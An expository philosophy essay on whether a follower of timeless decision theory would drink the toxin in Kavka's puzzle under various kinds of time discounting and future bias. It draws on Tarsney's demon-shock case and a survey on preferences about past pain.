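Suppose the scanner is perfect and you accept TDT's reason for drinking even after you have seen the money. You therefore treat the reward as yours if your output is "drink" and not yours if it is "refuse". Let R be the value of the reward and C the cost of the illness, each measured at the time it happens. Let u be the weight you give the reward when you decide in the afternoon, and v the weight you give the illness. The two outputs are then worth

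- drink: u × R − v × C
- refuse: 0

and you drink when u × R is greater than v × C.

Suppose R is 1,000,000 and C is 10,000. A time-neutral person sets both weights at 1 and compares 990,000 with 0, as before. The illness starts soon after you drink, so most people would set its weight, v, close to 1. You will then drink as long as u, the weight on the reward, is more than 0.01, so you could care 98% less about the reward than you did at midnight and still drink.

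With a fallible scanner, the left side becomes (p − q) × u × R, where p and q are again the chances of the reward if you would drink and if you would refuse. A weak link between your choice and the scan can then combine with a weak concern for the past to make you refuse, even if neither would do so alone. If p exceeds q by only 0.05 and you are time-neutral, you compare 50,000 with 10,000 and drink. If the scanner is perfect but u is 0.15, you compare 150,000 with 10,000 and still drink. If p exceeds q by only 0.05 and u is 0.15, you compare 7,500 with 10,000 and refuse.

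### Money you have yet to spend

The payment is past by the afternoon, but nearly everything the recipient will do with the money is still to come. Suppose she has absolute future bias and will spend $20,000 a year for fifty years. In the afternoon she still weighs the same million against the same illness, so she drinks. She would refuse only if she had already enjoyed more than 99% of everything the money would ever bring her, which is unlikely after a few hours.

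Near bias could still stop her from drinking, because it reduces the value of spending years away. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the fifty years of spending are worth about $365,000 to her now, far more than she would pay to avoid the illness. She would refuse only if the rate reached about 200% a year, at which a benefit a year away counts for a third as much as an immediate one. Anyone that impatient would presumably spend the money faster. In any case, she would have turned the deal down the evening before, so her preferences would not have changed overnight.

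A follower of timeless decision theory can drink the toxin in Kavka's original puzzle even if they care nothing about the past and discount the future at a fairly high rate.

### A reward that is over by the afternoon

The past matters only if the billionaire's reward doesn't last. Suppose that if you intend at midnight to drink, he gives you an hour of bliss that ends at 10 a.m. The bliss is 100 times as good as the illness is bad, and it leaves no afterglow or pleasant memories, though you know that it happened. At 3 p.m. you decide whether to drink. You still drink when u × R is greater than v × C, but now the whole reward is five hours in the past.

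The table compares four ways of weighting it, with an extra row for a steeper version of one. For simplicity, the table treats the illness as happening at 3 p.m.

| How you weight events | Weight of the bliss relative to the illness | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Equally, whenever they happen | 1 | Drink |
| By calendar date, 10% less for each later hour | 1.69 | Drink |
| By distance from now in both directions, 10% less per hour | 0.59 | Drink |
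| By distance from now in both directions, 65% less per hour | 0.005 | Refuse |
| Absolute future bias | 0 | Refuse |

A person who discounts exponentially by calendar date, including past dates, always counts an earlier event for more than a later one. The bliss comes before the illness, so the steeper her discount rate, the more readily she drinks. At 60% an hour, the bliss would count about 98 times as much as the illness, and she would drink even if the bliss were only a fiftieth as good as the illness is bad. Podgorski calls this kind of bias "uncentered" because it doesn't depend on where the present is. The discounter ranks the options the same way at midnight and at 3 p.m., so she can foresee that she will drink. Perhaps few people care about time in this way, although *Future bias in action* mentions a study in which some participants preferred good events to be in the distant past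 rather than the recent past.

Discounting events by their distance from now is a "centered" bias, and it produces a change of mind. At midnight the bliss is nearer than the illness, so it counts for more. By the afternoon it is more distant. Even so, you refuse only if an event's weight falls by about 60% an hour, since five hours at that rate leave about 1% of the original weight. If the illness is spread evenly over the next 24 hours, discounting reduces its weight too, so the fall has to be about 81% an hour. Nobody could plan a day while discounting this steeply, and McCluskey's own rate is far lower.

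A person with absolute future bias gives past bliss no weight and future illness full weight, so she refuses to drink, even though she accepts that her output settled whether she had the bliss. At midnight, when both events lay ahead, she wanted the deal. But she could foresee her refusal, so she could not form the intention to drink and never got the reward. A low discount rate for the future is therefore not enough to make her drink. Her rate could even be zero, if she holds what Greene, Holcombe and colleagues (2021), in *The Rationality of Near Bias toward both Future and Past Event*, call the "traditional hybrid view", which rejects near bias but not future bias.

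Partial future bias is much less of an obstacle to drinking. If you give every past pleasure a fifth of its original weight, the bliss is still worth 20 times the illness, and you drink. In *How Much Do We Discount Past Pleasures?*, Greene, Latham and colleagues distinguish a "fragile" preference for future pleasures, which disappears when the past pleasure is larger, from a "robust" one, which persists. The answers about favorite meals in the astronaut experiment suggest that most people's preference is fragile, so they would probably give the bliss enough weight to drink.

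A future-biased person could also let her midnight preferences decide. Under UDT she already uses her earlier probabilities. In its usual form, UDT doesn't allow for future bias, because it ranks whole histories of the world and this ranking doesn't change when an event passes from the future into the past. But if she also used the weights she gave the bliss and the illness at midnight, both would count in full, and she would drink. She would then be making herself ill for something she no longer cares about at all. This makes her more like Ulysses than the original drinker is, because her preferences really do change.

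### When a low discount rate matters

A low discount rate does matter if you discount by distance in both directions and the gap is long. Suppose the billionaire's scan and the bliss both come tomorrow, but the time to drink comes fifty years later. In this version, the illness is a tenth as bad as the bliss is good, and you discount at 5% a year.

At the start, the bliss has its full weight and the illness has a weight of 1/1.05⁵⁰, or about 0.087. You compare R with 0.0087 × R, and the deal looks excellent. After fifty years the weights have swapped, so the bliss is worth 0.087 × R and the illness 0.1 × R, and you refuse to drink. You would approve of the plan for more than 48 years and turn against it about 17 months before you had to drink. If you can foresee this at the start, you can't form the intention and you don't get the bliss.

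In general, a person who discounts by distance refuses to drink if the gap is longer than log(R/C) / log(1 + r) years, where r is the annual discount rate. The table gives this limit for three rates.

| Discount rate | Reward worth 10 times the illness | Reward worth 100 times the illness |
|---|---|---|
| McCluskey's (75% concern after ten years) | 80 years | 160 years |
| 5% a year | 47 years | 94 years |
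| 30% a year | 9 years | 18 years |

No single rate is low enough for every problem, because the decision also depends on the length of the gap and how far the reward exceeds the illness. McCluskey allows for this by asking for a low rate only over the period the problem covers. He also thinks time-neutrality is a good enough approximation for most activities, because people rarely need to look more than a decade ahead. After ten years at his rate, he would refuse only if the illness were more than three-quarters as bad as the reward was good. After fifty years, the bliss would still have a weight of 0.24, and he would drink where the person with a 5% rate refuses.

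However, his condition doesn't apply to every way of discounting. Someone who discounts by calendar date at 5% a year gives the bliss about 11.5 times the weight of an equally large harm fifty years later, both at the start and at the end. She drinks, and a higher rate would strengthen her preference. Someone with absolute future bias refuses as soon as the bliss is over, even if the gap is a minute.

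McCluskey is among the people who need a low discount rate, because he discounts distant selves for being less connected to him, and that reason applies to the past as well as the future. Podgorski makes the same point about beliefs, values and memories, which people share about as much with their recent past selves as with their near future selves.

Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, argues that discounting on this ground is not exponential. The argument runs roughly as follows.

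1. You care about a future self in proportion to how many of your present memories, beliefs and traits will survive in that self.
2. Each of these connections has a constant chance of decaying in any short period, but some decay faster than others.
3. The fragile connections mostly go first, so the ones that remain are more durable.
4. Your concern therefore falls quickly at first and more slowly later, which is not exponential discounting.
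5. If you also discount in the same way every day, someone can offer you a series of trades that leaves you worse off at some times and better off at none.

Ahmed illustrates the last step with Alice, who expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she gives up 20 of Wednesday's units for 30 more on Thursday. On Tuesday, when Wednesday is close, she gives up 40 of Thursday's units for 10 more on Wednesday, which leaves her with 50 on each day.

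McCluskey's figure of 75% after a decade is compatible with this pattern. Suppose half of his connections are permanent and the other half shrink by half every ten years. He would then be 75% connected to himself after ten years, 62.5% after twenty and about 52% after fifty. If all his connections shrank at a constant rate instead, only 24% would remain after fifty years. The permanent connections would therefore make him even more willing to drink after fifty years than a constant rate would, though someone could in principle use Ahmed's trades to exploit him.

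Podgorski doubts that a pain should matter less to someone because they are less connected to the self who feels it. In his example, Jekyll must take a pill that removes his memories and alters his personality for a day. He can have a painful one-hour operation before he takes the pill or a two-hour operation while it is working. Podgorski thinks Jekyll should clearly choose the shorter operation, even though he has little connection to his drugged self. If that is right, McCluskey also has less reason to discount past pleasures, and a long gap would matter less to whether he should drink.

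### Cases in which a choice settles the past

Philosophers have often assumed that future bias affects people's feelings but not their actions, because nobody can choose between a past pain and a future one. The blog post *Preferring Pains to be Past* (2007) makes this point about Parfit's examples. It finds no genuinely possible choice that could reveal a preference for pains to be past, and considers imaginary choices involving time travel or a god who foresees what you will do.

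Tarsney devised a case of this kind. In Podgorski's retelling, a demon has given Tim thousands of equally unpleasant electric shocks over several days, and Tim has lost count. The demon now offers him one last shock. A minion with a time machine will carry instructions back to the start. If Tim takes the shock, the instructions will be to give him 10,000 shocks. If he refuses, they will be to give him 10,005.

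Taking the shock is like drinking the toxin, because Tim would accept a pain now for a benefit that is already over. By the weighted condition, he should take it if past pain has more than a fifth of the weight of future pain, so he takes it if he is time-neutral and refuses if he has absolute future bias. Tarsney's case therefore supports the main result of the finished-pleasure variant, that weighting the past differently can change what a person does when her choice settles something in the past. But the time machine makes Tim's choice a cause of the earlier shocks, so a follower of CDT would have the same reason to take the last shock as anyone else. The case therefore doesn't test the logical dependence that TDT relies on, and Tim's discount rate for the future doesn't affect his choice.

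Tarsney also shows how to set up the choice without time travel. Podgorski notes that this version works if EDT is correct but not if CDT is. A follower of TDT would agree with EDT here if the number of past shocks depended on the output of her computation, for example because the demon had simulated her. This would be the closest published parallel to a toxin puzzle with a finished reward.

Unlike Sullivan, Tarsney thinks it is intuitively reasonable for Tim to refuse. The usual defenses of future bias are that we can't affect the past and that time passes. Tim can affect the past, so the passage of time has to justify his refusal. Anyone who denies that time really passes may then have to give up ordinary attitudes to past and future pain.

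Podgorski adds an earlier offer to the case to argue against future bias. On the first day, the demon offers to make the next three shocks painless if Tim will accept two extra shocks after his final decision. All five shocks are still ahead, so Tim agrees. Later he refuses the last shock, as a future-biased person would. He suffers 10,004 painful shocks, but would have suffered only 10,001 if he had turned down the first offer and accepted the second. He is worse off by the standards of both his earlier and his later self.

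Missing the hour of bliss, however, doesn't show that a person has frustrated herself from every point of view. Her refusal leaves her midnight self worse off, which gives that self a reason to wish for different preferences. But her afternoon self has no illness ahead and doesn't mind having missed a pleasure that would be over by now.

Antti Kauppinen's view, as *Future bias in action* describes it, would count against her more directly. He thinks future bias is rationally impermissible when it would influence a choice, or when it contradicts an earlier preference that a person has already acted on. If your choice counts as bearing on a reward that depends on your output, he would expect you to set the bias aside and drink. Dale Dorsey expects people to keep the bias even then. He thinks few people with a time machine or a hotline to God would choose a short operation today to undo a ten-hour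 one yesterday.

Fusco's chapter *Epistemic Time Bias in Newcomb's Problem* (2018) connects Newcomb's problem with epistemic time bias, which concerns belief and evidence. The chapter therefore doesn't test the weights in the drinking condition, which concern how much pleasures and pains matter.

### What people say they would choose

*Future bias in action* tests these predictions in a survey based on Tarsney's case. The researchers analyzed answers from 743 people in the United States, after excluding those who failed to answer or misunderstood the story. Participants imagined that aliens had given them thousands of shocks. If they had already received 10,000 shocks, they would get one more. If they had received either 10,001 or 10,100, they would get no more.

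In half the versions, participants could choose a schedule, and an alien would then travel back a week to report the choice. In the others, the aliens had assigned the schedules at random, so participants could only hope for a particular one. Some participants said what they would choose or hope for, and others said which option was better. The table gives the percentage who favored having no further shock.

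| Question | One extra past shock | 100 extra past shocks |
|---|---|---|
| What would you hope for? | 76.2% | 69.0% |
| Which schedule is better? | 83.7% | 66.3% |
| What would you choose? | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| Which choice is better? | 64.9% | 40.2% |

Being able to affect the past weakened the bias without removing it, which fits neither Kauppinen's expectation nor Dorsey's.

The right-hand column uses the same 100-to-1 ratio as the hour of bliss. If participants fully accepted the story, the 60% who would refuse the last shock give past pain less than 1% of the weight of future pain. But some may not have accepted it. The researchers suggest that people who have never been able to affect the past may struggle to imagine that they can. In terms of the drinking condition, these people may have set p − q too low, not u. People also seem to discount past pains more than past pleasures, so more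 of them might accept an illness for an hour of bliss than a shock to avoid earlier shocks.

When 100 past shocks were at stake, 53.3% of people asked which choice was better favored taking the last shock, but only 36.7% of those asked what they would choose said they would take it. Different people answered the two questions, but the researchers suspect that some people find neutrality appealing and still feel inclined to favor the future. Someone like this might sincerely think that she ought to drink the toxin after her hour of bliss, yet expect to refuse when the time came. That expectation would keep her from intending to drink, and so from having the bliss.
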